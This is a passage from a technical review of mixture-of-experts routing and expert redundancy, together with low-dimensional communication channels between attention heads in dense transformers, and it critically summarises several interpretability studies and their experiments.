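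They also doubt that people can interpret the resulting specialisation. They took 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems and recorded which experts three MoE models used for each solution. For every solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of expert use. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both divided by the number on either. The lists for different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60 percent, roughly as much as the lists for one model's solutions to different problems. When one model solved the same problem more than once, the overlap was much higher.

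Whether an overlap of 60 percent is high or low depends on how evenly the model uses its experts. If it used them all equally, each list would contain 80 percent of them, and two random lists would overlap by about 67 percent. Real use is less even, so the lists would be shorter and the chance overlap lower. The comparison between conditions is more informative, because it suggests that who wrote a solution affects expert use about as much as which problem it solves. But a solution can contain thousands of tokens, and combining them loses each token's path. The result is therefore evidence against simple interpretations of which experts a whole text uses, but it doesn't show whether the paths of individual tokens have clear meanings.

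Ye and colleagues could accept that hidden states determine routing, since the control subspace is part of the hidden state. The two accounts differ over which similarities between hidden states matter. Wang and colleagues measure similarity along the main directions in which hidden states vary, while Ye and colleagues consider only the directions that the router reads. Labzin and colleagues found that the directions the router reads predict expert choices much better.

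The router also influences how the hidden state forms. When training acts to raise an expert's score, it pushes the hidden state in the direction of that expert's row in the router's matrix, which lies inside the control subspace. In a 2022 paper described by Wong and colleagues, Chi and colleagues argued that this pressure eventually concentrates hidden states in the space spanned by the experts' rows, which they called representation collapse. Complete collapse evidently hasn't happened in the models that Labzin and colleagues studied, because the main directions of those models' hidden states don't account for many of the router's choices. But the pressure means that a router can help create the groups it later sorts.

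Load balancing can also change specialisation without changing the number of dimensions a router reads. Wang and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues' (2025) finding that applying the balancing loss to small groups of training examples, instead of large ones, produced models that used the same experts for every topic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the directions shared by the tokens vary from one small group to the next, so a router that keeps suppressing them can't settle on the directions that distinguish topics. They haven't tested this explanation by training models.

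## Are experts redundant, and does the routing signal explain it?

Two experts are redundant if a model would perform almost as well without one of them. Researchers rarely test this directly and more often measure overlap, but experts can overlap by receiving the same inputs, computing similar functions, or writing to the same directions of the residual stream, and each can happen without the others.

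Take four toy experts that process a hidden state (a, b):

| Expert | Output |
|---|---|
| A | (a, 0) |
| B | (b, 0) |
| C | (0, a) |
| D | (2a, 0) |

A and D compute the same function at different strengths, so one could replace the other. B writes to the same direction as A but reads a different entry, while C reads the same entry as A but writes to a different direction. The router could send any two of these experts the same tokens or entirely different ones.

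To measure overlap in inputs, one can count the experts that two texts share, or compare the hidden states that two experts receive. For functions, one can compare the experts' *Jacobians*, which are tables of how much each output entry changes when each input entry rises slightly. Written as lists, A's Jacobian is (1, 0, 0, 0) and D's is (2, 0, 0, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1, while every other pair scores 0. For written directions, one can apply the singular value decomposition to each expert's output matrix and compare the strongest directions.

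### The same experts in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into nine domains, including mathematics, the humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they averaged the router's weights over the questions and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model runs per token. In OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the number of experts on both of two domains' lists, divided by the number on either, was about 0.87 on average. For lists of eight, this corresponds to an average of between seven and eight shared experts. In the layers the paper highlights, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30 and 70 percent of the total routing weight.

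These figures probably reflect how exam questions end more than how the router handles ordinary text. By default, the researchers recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. If the questions end in the same few words, the router gets much the same input each time, whatever the subject.

The paper's measure of inequality supports the same conclusion. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts get equal weight and close to 1 when one expert gets all of it. OLMoE averaged 0.90, slightly above the 0.875 it would have if every question used the same 8 of the 64 experts equally. But OLMoE's developers trained it with a load-balancing loss, so its experts can't be this unequal across text in general.

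This paper's own intervention suggests that an expert can be used in every domain without being redundant. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the researchers blocked the committee one layer at a time and let the router's remaining weight go to other experts. The share of correct answers fell from 39 percent to 12, 9 or 3 percent, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3 percent to more than a third. The other experts couldn't take over the committee's role. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking random experts, or other experts that run equally often, so we can't tell how much more the committee matters than the others.

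### Pruning on prompts and on generated text

Wang and colleagues, a separate group, pruned gpt-oss-20b in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They ran one handwritten paragraph through the model and kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last few layers. On prompts from four topics, pruning the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10 percent. The loss rose substantially when the text also included an answer, whether gpt-oss or another model wrote the answer.

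A developer who tested only on prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that most of these experts are dispensable. The deeper layers of gpt-oss route even unrelated prompts alike, so most of the 20 removed experts were probably doing little on prompts. They were not redundant, because they became important once the model had to answer.

A loss increase of "less than 10 percent" may also be more serious than it sounds. If the loss was 2.5 before pruning, a 10 percent increase would raise perplexity by 28 percent.

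Expert use on the prompt doesn't predict expert use in the answer either. Wang and colleagues gave another model, Ling-mini, pairs of related requests, such as explaining a concept in plain language and explaining it in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in each pair. During the answers, its expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. A pruning test therefore needs generated text of the kind the model will have to write.

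### Do experts that run together cover different things?

A model that runs eight experts per token might use them to handle different parts of the hidden state. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) tested this using the hidden states that enter the router, so the test covers the experts' inputs, not their outputs.

They first measured how separate the experts' inputs are. For each expert, they fitted a 128-dimensional subspace to the hidden states it received. They then divided the average distance between two experts' subspaces by the typical distance between an expert's subspace and subspaces fitted to small neighbourhoods of its own tokens. If the experts' inputs occupied separate regions, this ratio would be well above 1. Across 18 layers of six models, it ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, so two experts' inputs differ about as much as inputs within a single expert do.

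The experts still aren't interchangeable. In all 18 layers, the subspaces of the experts that ran on a token fitted its hidden state better than the subspaces of a comparable set of experts that didn't run. In the median layer, the comparable set left 28 percent more of the hidden state unexplained.

To find out whether the chosen experts complement one another, Tian and colleagues took them in order of router score. The experts counted so far explain part of the hidden state, and the next one explains some share of what remains. They compared that share with the share explained by a rival, the highest-scoring expert that didn't run. Then they repeated the comparison after replacing the earlier experts with other sets of the same size. These invented figures show the typical pattern:

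| Experts already counted | Next chosen expert explains | Rival explains | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that really ran | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| Other experts | 35% | 26% | 9 points |

If the chosen experts complemented one another, a chosen expert's lead over its rival would be larger alongside the experts it actually ran with (the top row). In all 39 comparisons, across OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the chosen expert beat the rival, but its lead was smaller alongside those experts.

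This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. The router picks all the experts for a token from one hidden state, so they all tend to match its most prominent directions, and the first few leave less for the next to add. Experts can also produce different outputs from the same directions.

Tian and colleagues measured how much each additional expert improved next-token prediction. The improvement was clear in 24 of 39 cases and uncertain in the other 15. In OLMoE's last layer, adding the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091 and the eighth by 0.003. Additions clearly helped in 17 of 21 cases in OLMoE and all 3 in Mixtral, but only 4 of 15 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B. That model also runs two shared experts for every token, which may reduce what the routed experts can add. Of the three models, it seems the most likely to have expendable lower-ranked experts.

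They also trained small models from scratch. Some ran one of four large experts per token, and others ran two of eight experts half the size, which takes about the same computation. The models that ran two experts had a lower loss in all three pairs of runs, by about 0.10, or roughly 10 percent in perplexity. Running several experts per token can therefore improve a model, although the second design also has 28 possible combinations of experts instead of 4 single experts to choose from.

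### Do experts compute the same function?

Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, compared the Jacobians of experts in Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen1.5-MoE, averaging each expert's Jacobian over each of two collections of text. The mean similarity between experts was 0.03 to 0.09 in Mixtral, depending on the layer and text, and essentially zero in Qwen1.5-MoE. Similarities between unrelated experts would be positive and negative equally often, so Mixtral's experts have a little in common but are far from being copies of each other.

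The inputs overlapped much more. For each expert, Liu weighted the hidden states by the router's weights and took the five directions along which they varied most. The distance between two experts' sets of directions is

distance = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² + θ₄² + θ₅²),

where the θs are the angles between the two subspaces. It is 0 for identical subspaces and 3.51 for perpendicular ones. The averages ran from 2.1 to 2.7. Two experts with two of the five directions in common and the rest perpendicular would be 2.7 apart, and with three in common they would be 2.2 apart.

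Liu concludes that experts perform different operations on overlapping inputs, and warns that merging experts because their inputs look alike could destroy useful functions. That fits the results from Tian and colleagues. But a Jacobian describes only small changes around a given hidden state, and an average over many tokens can hide cases where two experts behave alike. Liu also didn't test the conclusion by removing experts.

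### Do experts write to the same directions?

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) studied one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has a width of 2,816 and runs 8 of 128 experts per token. Each expert's output is a weighted sum of 704 fixed vectors, one per neuron, so it can occupy at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the width. Only four subspaces of that size fit without overlapping, so if experts use all their dimensions, the eight that run for a token must share some.

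Knowing which expert ran thus narrows down where its output can lie. To test whether this is useful, Bistras and Johnson trained sparse dictionaries to reconstruct the experts' outputs. One dictionary per expert captured 51.8 percent of the variation. Dictionaries of the same total size, assigned by the expert's rank in the router's ordering, captured 48.1 percent. When they shuffled which dictionary went with which expert for every text, the figure fell to 38.7 percent. An expert's identity evidently carries information about its output, but they haven't measured how much of this comes from the subspace alone, or how many of the 704 dimensions the outputs use.

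Huang, Dong and colleagues (*SD-MoE*, 2026) found that experts' weights overlap more than the available space requires. They ranked the directions of each expert's matrices by strength, using input directions for the matrices that read the hidden state and output directions for the one that writes to it, and compared the strongest 1 percent across experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, similarity averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for these directions and about 0.1 for weaker ones. In the DeepSeek model, the strongest 1 percent accounted for over 30 percent of the total squared strength.

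The overlap score is the cosine between the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces. One percent of 2,048 dimensions is about 20, and two random 20-dimensional subspaces would score just under 0.2, so the overlap is greater than chance. But two experts that shared one direction and had 19 unrelated ones would score 1, so a high score shows that experts have at least one closely aligned direction but doesn't show that they are similar overall.

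Two experts in Qwen1.5-MoE may read the same strong direction and turn it into different outputs, as toy experts A and C do. This would explain why one study found that the experts' weights overlap strongly while another found that their functions are unrelated.

### Routers and experts learn from the same tokens

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trace part of this structure to training. Each neuron inside an expert starts by multiplying its weights by the hidden state x, just as the router does with that expert's row. For each token the expert processes, the gradient of the prediction loss (the slope that training follows) is

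for the router's row: one number × x

for the neuron's weights: another number × x.

If an expert doesn't run on a token, neither its router row nor its neurons get a gradient from that token. Over time, both accumulate weighted sums of the hidden states that the router sent to that expert. The coefficients in the two sums can have opposite signs, and AdamW rescales every entry, so the row and the neurons needn't end up pointing the same way.

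Ahrac and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In all three, experts with higher router scores tended to have stronger initial responses in their neurons. Chosen experts responded more strongly than unchosen ones on both of the measures used in OLMoE, but on only one of the two in Qwen3.

They also deleted the router's direction for each chosen expert in OLMoE from that expert's input, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as deleting a typical perpendicular direction taken from the same expert's weights. This suggests that the experts use the signal that selected them, but the loss may have risen more because the deletion removed a larger part of the hidden state, since the router chooses experts whose directions have a large component in the hidden state.

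The coupling is close enough that averages can replace most of what a router learns. Ahrac and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model in which each expert's router row was a running average of the hidden states sent to that expert. The model had a perplexity of 15.40, compared with 15.01 with a learned router, and balanced the load better. The averages did worst on rare tokens and on tokens that fell between experts.

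### What load balancing does to the router

A load-balancing loss interferes with this process. It depends on every expert's probability for every token, so it gives each router row a gradient along every hidden state, including those of tokens sent to other experts. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models from the same starting weights, one with a balancing loss and one that balanced load with biases alone. At three layers, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The model with the balancing loss also had a z-loss, which penalizes large router scores and may have contributed to the difference.

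They argue that more similar rows make it harder for the router to tell experts apart, which reduces specialisation. The cosines alone don't support that. Suppose two experts have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a similarity of 0. Adding 3 to the last entry of both raises the similarity to 0.9 but shifts both scores equally, so the router's choices don't change. To show that the balancing loss makes routing less selective, one would have to centre the rows and then check whether the differences between them shrank.

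The effect on quality was also tiny. Perplexity was 15.09 with the balancing loss and 15.01 without it. Ahrac and colleagues didn't report whether the experts themselves became more alike.

### What the text does to the experts

Huang and colleagues attribute the redundancy to the data instead. Hidden states from different texts share their strongest directions, so every expert gets updates along those directions, whichever tokens it receives. Suppose a router sorts tokens perfectly, sending (10, 1) to one expert and (10, −1) to another. If each expert's update is proportional to its input, the two updates have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the experts learn nearly the same thing even though they receive different tokens.

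Their measurements in Qwen1.5-MoE fit this account. Gradients for different experts were closely aligned within the strongest 1 percent of directions and much less aligned elsewhere. Nearly all tokens activated the strongest directions in the weights, and shuffling the words changed the hidden states more along those directions than along the others. This suggests that experts share general information about word order and grammar.

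Huang and colleagues also found that the router's rows align with these common directions. They concluded that the router chooses experts using information that doesn't distinguish them. The objection about adding 3 to both rows applies here too.

### Training experts to overlap less

If overlap wastes capacity, reducing it should improve the model. Huang and colleagues split each expert's matrices into a common part, which all experts use and update, and a private part restricted to the remaining directions. The similarity between experts' strongest directions fell below 0.1. Much of that drop results from the design itself, because each expert still adds the common part to its own before processing a token. Accuracy on eight tasks rose from 50.5 to 54.0 percent in a small Qwen-style model, from 55.3 to 57.2 in a larger one, and from 50.5 to 51.5 in a DeepSeek-style model, which already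 had shared experts. The new design can also be trained at higher learning rates, so some of the gain may come from easier training rather than less redundancy.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, left the architecture alone and added two losses. One penalises similar neuron activations in experts that process the same token. The other rewards confident routing from an expert in one layer to particular experts in the next. These are the perplexities for a standard MoE design at three sizes:

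| Added to the load-balancing loss | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.01 | 12.50 | 9.68 |
| Earlier specialisation loss | 14.27 | 12.71 | 9.84 |
| The two new losses | 13.75 | 12.27 | 9.48 |
| z-loss | 13.80 | 12.33 | 9.52 |
| z-loss and the two new losses | 13.63 | 12.17 | 9.42 |

The new losses help at every size, but the z-loss, which is unrelated to overlap, helps almost as much. Adding the new losses to the z-loss improves perplexity by only about 1 percent. The earlier loss, which encourages perpendicular expert outputs and more varied router scores, made the models worse, so reducing overlap isn't always beneficial.

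The gains were larger in fine-tuning, where Hu and colleagues report average improvements of 3.9 and 4.6 percentage points across eight benchmarks for two DeepSeek models. In a medium-sized model trained from scratch, running 6 experts per token with the new losses worked slightly better than running 10 without them.

It's unclear whether the experts became less redundant, because the penalty compares neurons by position. An expert and a copy of it with the neurons reordered compute the same function, but their activation vectors can have a similarity near 0, so the penalty for this duplication would be small. Comparing the experts' outputs or Jacobians before and after training would avoid this problem.

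### Is the narrow control subspace to blame?

None of these studies changed the size of the control subspace and then measured how redundant the experts became. The experiments with compressed routers changed its size but measured model quality instead.

In the closest controlled test, Liu trained two small models with eight experts per layer, one running two experts per token and the other running all eight. The distance between the experts' input subspaces was 2.46 with two experts running and 0.48 with all eight, and some pairs of experts had very similar Jacobians. The smaller distance is expected, since every expert then receives every token. Both models had the same kind of router with eight rows, so the size of the control subspace can't explain the difference in the experts' functions.

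Comparing existing models weakly supports the narrow-subspace explanation. Mixtral's router has at most 7 dimensions that matter after centring, while Qwen1.5-MoE's has up to 59, and Mixtral's experts have more similar Jacobians. But Mixtral also has far fewer and larger experts. Wang and colleagues also suggest that its developers probably built it by *upcycling*, or starting the experts as copies of a dense model's feed-forward layer, and some of that similarity could have survived training.

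The other two causes have better evidence. Qiu and colleagues' result on balancing over small groups of examples links overlapping use to load balancing, and Huang and colleagues' account links overlapping weights to the text. A narrow router could still add to the redundancy by sending each expert a more mixed set of tokens, but a wider one wouldn't remove it. In the example with (10, 1) and (10, −1), the router already separates the tokens perfectly, yet the experts still get almost the same update.

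## Do models without experts also direct computation through small subspaces?

In a dense model, no single matrix determines which parts run, so the exact split into router-visible and router-blind parts has no counterpart for a whole layer. A single attention head does have a similar split. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for this kind of work, has a width of 768, and each head computes its query from only 64 dimensions of the current token's hidden state. The other 704 don't affect that query. But each layer has 12 heads, and 12 × 64 = 768, so every direction of the hidden state affects at least one head's query unless some of the heads' subspaces overlap exactly. The feed-forward layer that follows has 3,072 neurons, each of which responds to its own direction, so its output can also depend on every direction of its input.

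Developers can build a small routing space into a dense model. In a design called attention residuals, each layer chooses how strongly to draw on the outputs of earlier layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) computes these choices from keys with fewer entries than the hidden state, but keeps the outputs at full width. As with routers that have few experts, the argument is that a key only has to distinguish among a small number of sources.

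Ordinary dense models have no such limit, so the question is whether particular signals that steer attention happen to be low-dimensional. Finding a small subspace that a behaviour depends on doesn't settle this, because the subspace may be necessary for the behaviour without directing it. A signal is *necessary* for a behaviour if deleting it breaks the behaviour. It *directs* the behaviour if changing its value predictably redirects the computation, for example by making a head look at the second name in a sentence instead of the first.

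### Scoring the connection between two heads

Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for the overlap between the directions one head writes to and the directions a later head reads from. The later head can read the earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values, and they call these three cases query, key and value composition. Query and key composition affect which positions the later head attends to, and value composition affects what it copies.

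Call the writing head's matrix W and the reading head's matrix R. Let |M| be the size of a matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The composition score is

C = |RW| / (|R| × |W|).

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the writer can only add multiples of (3, 4). Its matrix W has rank one and size 5. A reader that takes only the first number has R = (1, 0), so RW is 3 and C is 3/5, or 0.6. For a reader that takes only the second number, C is 0.8. For a reader with the row (4, −3), C is 0 because RW is 12 − 12 = 0, and for one with the row (3, 4), C is 1. For rank-one pairs like these, C is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ignoring its sign.

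The example also gives the chance level. The readers (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and their squared scores, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. With d dimensions, the squared scores of d perpendicular readers always add up to 1, so they average 1/d. A reader pointing in a random direction has the same expected squared score. Wang proves that this chance level is exact for matrices of any rank, because the squared score is then a weighted average of squared cosines:

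C² = sum over all pairs of directions of (reader's share) × (writer's share) × cos².

Each share is the fraction of a matrix's total squared strength along one direction. In GPT-2 small, the chance level of C² is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

Because of this averaging, a low score for two whole heads doesn't rule out a strong connection through one direction. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each use 64 directions with equal strength. If they share exactly one direction and the others are random, C² is about 0.0015, barely above chance. Even if all 64 directions coincide, C² is only 1/64, or about 0.016.

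### One-dimensional channels between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) scored pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had shown to interact, but these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. The known connections stood out when the researchers used the singular value decomposition to break a head's matrix into 64 rank-one pieces and scored each piece separately.

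The main example is a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". A "mover" head copies a name into the answer, and several "inhibition" heads reduce its attention to the repeated name, John. In one inhibition head, a single piece scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. A head that detects repeated tokens was connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces, which makes the channel between them two-dimensional.

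Deleting the best-matched piece from one inhibition head usually weakened the effect on the mover head's attention by 7 to 14 percent. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-matched piece in every inhibition head, the mover head's preference for the correct name fell from 0.7 to 0.3, where 1 means all its attention goes to that name. Keeping only each head's *strongest* piece left just 0.04. The connection is therefore narrow, but it doesn't use the directions in which these heads write most strongly, and keeping the best piece in each head preserves less than half of the effect.

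They also changed the signal's value by replacing an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of one fixed direction, so the head no longer passed on any information from the sentence. Scaling the direction one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. This meets the standard for directing attention. The signal represents whether a name came first or second, not which name it is.

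Such edits can mislead, because pushing a hidden state along a direction may change the output through parts of the model that don't normally use that direction. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal between pairs of nearly identical sentences. The swap erased 97.5 percent of the model's average preference for the original answer, but it changed the answer in only 35 percent of cases. In earlier work, a direction trained specifically to flip the answer did so in 45 percent of cases. The channel therefore strongly influences which name the model chooses, though other parts of the model also contribute.

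The researchers found the limits of such a small space with a longer task. The prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. By changing a single direction, the researchers could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. With three directions, they could move it to any object, but each object's region of the space shrank as the list grew, and the regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Similar crowding limits how many sets of experts a narrow router can reliably choose.

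When the researchers set the three directions according to the position of the correct answer, accuracy rose from 64 to 86 percent with three objects. With eight objects, it rose to about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. These gains show that the signal determines much of what the model retrieves. Because the researchers had to know the answer to set the directions, the gains are not evidence that the model could have solved the task alone.

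### Why key composition looks different

Merullo and colleagues didn't find a comparable channel for key composition when they looked at its best-known case, *induction*, which is the ability to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, induction predicts "B". This takes at least two heads. At B's position, an earlier head attends to the previous token and writes that A came before B. At the second A, the induction head uses that record to attend to B and copy it. No single part of the earlier head stood out as the connection between the two heads.

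*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures overlap without weighting directions by their strength. Its measure adds up the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, so it equals the number of shared dimensions when the rest are perpendicular. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about 5.3. Among key connections, several of the highest-scoring ran from previous-token heads to induction heads. Wang found the same link with the ordinary composition score, by which one previous-token head had the strongest key connection into every induction head in GPT-2 small.

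A likely explanation is that the key signal has to carry more information. Choosing between two names takes one yes-or-no distinction, which a single direction can represent. Induction has to match any of about 50,000 tokens, and it would often pick the wrong position if they all lay along one or two directions. None of these studies tested this explanation. Yamagiwa and colleagues' result fits it, though, because a connection spread over many directions would be easier to find by measuring total overlap than by looking for one exceptional piece.

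### Every connection in a model

These studies mostly started from attention heads with known roles. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang instead scored every possible connection between a component that writes to the residual stream and a later one that reads from it. The map includes attention heads, individual feed-forward neurons, the embeddings and the final step that turns the hidden state into predictions. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such connections, nearly all between neurons.

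To decide whether a score was unusual, Wang compared it with the scores that the same two matrices would get if one were rotated at random. The mean and spread of these random scores have exact formulas, so the comparison needs no sampling. Across seven models, 70 to 89 percent of head-to-head connections were more than two standard deviations from chance. The table gives the shares above and below chance in two of them:

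| Type of connection | GPT-2 small: above | GPT-2 small: below | Pythia-6.9B: above | Pythia-6.9B: below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Query | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Value | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

A score below chance means that one head writes mostly to directions the other doesn't read. Training produces both patterns. In untrained models, only 2 to 3 percent of connections were that far above chance, and a similar share were that far below. In Pythia-160m, most key and query connections were already above chance after 1,000 training steps, while connections far below chance became common later.

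A pair of heads can count toward these percentages without exchanging useful information, because a trained model uses some directions of the residual stream much more than others, which makes its heads look different from randomly rotated ones. Wang therefore also compared each connection with others of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart. By this stricter standard, 1,051 of GPT-2 small's 28,512 head-to-head connections stood out. Even these are only *possible* routes for information, because we can't tell from the weights how much a model uses a connection on a given text.

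Grouping heads by these connections did identify a working unit. One group of 30 heads contained all five of GPT-2 small's main induction heads. Freezing the outputs of the whole group at their averages removed 94.7 percent of the model's induction ability, compared with about 2 percent for similar sets of random heads. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent. In GPT-2-medium, freezing a group of 47 heads removed 93.4 percent, while freezing only the main five removed 4.7 percent. Many heads can therefore contribute to the same behaviour, and studying only the obvious ones can badly underestimate what the others do.

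### Finding and deleting two dimensions

Wang then looked for directions that the whole model uses for induction. The method first scores each direction of the residual stream by how strongly it lines up with every head's query, key, value and output matrices, the embeddings and the final prediction step, weighting each matrix equally. The ten perpendicular directions with the highest total scores become candidates.

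From these ten, the method picks the two that carry the most information about position relative to token identity, because induction depends on knowing which token came before which. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, so this choice can be made from its weights alone. Pythia models have no such vectors because they encode position inside the attention calculation, so Wang ran 32 sequences of random tokens through the model and averaged the middle layer's hidden states at each position. The claim that the method uses only weights therefore applies to the GPT-2 models but not fully to the Pythia ones.

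The experiment deletes the two directions before every layer and before the final prediction, by subtracting each hidden state's projection onto them.

To measure induction, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model capable of induction can predict the second block but not the first, which is random. The *induction gain* is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, it was 12.56 − 0.25 = 12.31. The deletion reduced it to 12.84 − 11.89 = 0.95, a drop of 92 percent.

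The comparisons used other pairs of directions: the two along which hidden states vary most, the two coordinates with the largest values, the two main directions of the position vectors, and random pairs. The numbers in brackets are increases in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Chosen pair | Highest variance | Largest coordinates | Main position directions | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% (+1.6) | 87% (+7.0) | 58% (+4.2) | 31% (+0.4) | 0% (+0.1) |
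| GPT-2-medium | 83% (+3.4) | 89% (+7.7) | 71% (+5.1) | 2% (+0.1) | 1% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2-large | 82% (+1.3) | 87% (+3.4) | −19% (+1.8) | 2% (+0.0) | 0% (+0.0) |
| Pythia-160m | 96% (+8.1) | 42% (+3.8) | 35% (+2.4) | 32% (+4.2) | 3% (+0.2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86% (+9.7) | 78% (+7.2) | 84% (+6.9) | 88% (+6.5) | 0% (+0.0) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% (+8.6) | 85% (+8.2) | 37% (+8.4) | 68% (+9.3) | 0% (+0.0) |

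Deleting the chosen pair consistently removed most of the induction gain, while deleting random pairs removed almost none. The preference for positional directions also mattered, since deleting the two candidates with the highest total scores in Pythia-160m removed only 46 percent of the gain. Wang excluded a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, from the comparison because deleting random pairs removed 60 to 98 percent of its gain.

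### What else the deletion damages

On ordinary text, a loss increase of 1.6 multiplies GPT-2 small's perplexity by about five, and an increase of 3.4 multiplies GPT-2-medium's by 30. The Pythia models' loss rises by 8 to 10, which multiplies their perplexity by more than 3,000. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so these models have little or no ability left to predict text. A model that can't predict anything can't do induction either, so its induction gain will be close to zero.

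Wang notes that in the GPT-2 models, the loss on the first random block hardly changed, which suggests that the gain shrank because copying stopped. But loss on that block is a weak test of the model's other abilities, since its tokens are unpredictable. GPT-2 small's normal loss on it was already higher than uniform guessing would give.

The evidence for a specific effect is strongest in the GPT-2 models, where deleting the highest-variance directions removed about as much induction as deleting the chosen directions but harmed performance on ordinary text two to four times as much. In the Pythia models, deleting the chosen pair always did more damage than deleting the highest-variance pair. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the main position directions removed slightly more of the induction gain than deleting the chosen pair and did less damage.

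The plane chosen in Pythia-6.9B also contains a direction close to ones that the other methods found, with a cosine of 0.83 to a direction in the highest-variance plane and 0.84 to one in the plane of the two largest coordinates. Removing such a dominant direction would change the size of the hidden states, and therefore the normalisation, throughout the model. Wang's method of estimating position in these models may contribute to this overlap. Every sequence began with the same special token, and the first token's hidden state is often unlike all the others, so a "positional" direction may partly mark the start of the text.

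Freezing the group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small was more selective than deleting the two dimensions. It removed slightly more of the induction gain (94.7 percent versus 92 percent) but raised the loss on ordinary text by less (0.51 versus 1.6). This difference would be expected if many other behaviours also depend on the two dimensions.

The deletion therefore shows that induction needs these directions, but not that they control it. Showing control would require changing the values along them, as Merullo and colleagues did with the inhibition signal. For example, one could give a token the coordinates of a position five places earlier, then check whether the induction heads shift their attention by five places. Wang doesn't report such a test.

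### A subspace for the task, or for the answer?

A model can also work out a task from examples in its prompt. After "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", it should answer "Rome". *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many dimensions encode which task the examples define. The tests used Llama-3-8B, a dense model with a width of 4,096, and covered 34 relations, such as country and capital, with 12 examples per prompt.

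For each question, they also made a corrupted prompt, for instance by shuffling the answers in the examples so that the relation was no longer consistent. They then copied parts of the hidden state from the normal run into the corrupted run at layer 30, close to the end of the model:

| Copied from the normal run | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% |
| The task subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
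| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| The whole hidden state | 4,096 | 65.5% |

The normal prompt gave 66.0 percent, so the 73 dimensions recovered 20.5 of the 26 lost percentage points, or 78.8 percent of the loss. Different samples and prompt lengths gave subspaces of 61 to 74 dimensions. The exact number also depends on the researchers' decision to keep enough directions to account for 98 percent of the relationship they were measuring.

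Tang and colleagues also changed the task instead of just restoring it. They took a hidden state from a prompt about one relation and inserted its component in the 73-dimensional subspace into a prompt about another. The model then gave the answer for the inserted relation in 58.8 percent of cases. The rate was 2.3 percent with random subspaces of the same size and 3.3 percent with subspaces fitted to unrelated tasks, about the same as with no intervention.

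This result may not show that the subspace directs computation, because the signal may contain the answer rather than the task. The researchers found the subspace by looking for directions of the hidden state that vary with the vectors the model uses to produce the correct answer's first token. At layer 30, the model has nearly finished choosing that token. Copying the hidden state's components along these directions could therefore supply "Rome" directly, without making the model look for a capital. The swaps between relations don't rule this out. They used entities that take part in both relations, so the inserted hidden state could already contain the right answer for that entity.

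Taking the signal from a prompt about a different entity would separate the two explanations. If the model is answering a question about Japan's language and receives the signal from a prompt about France's capital, an answer of "Tokyo" would show that the subspace carries the relation, while "Paris" would show that it carries the answer. In a related analysis, the coordinates in the subspace clustered by relation and hardly at all by prompt format. A task signal could produce this clustering, but so could an answer signal, because answers to the same relation resemble one another (capitals, for example, are all cities).

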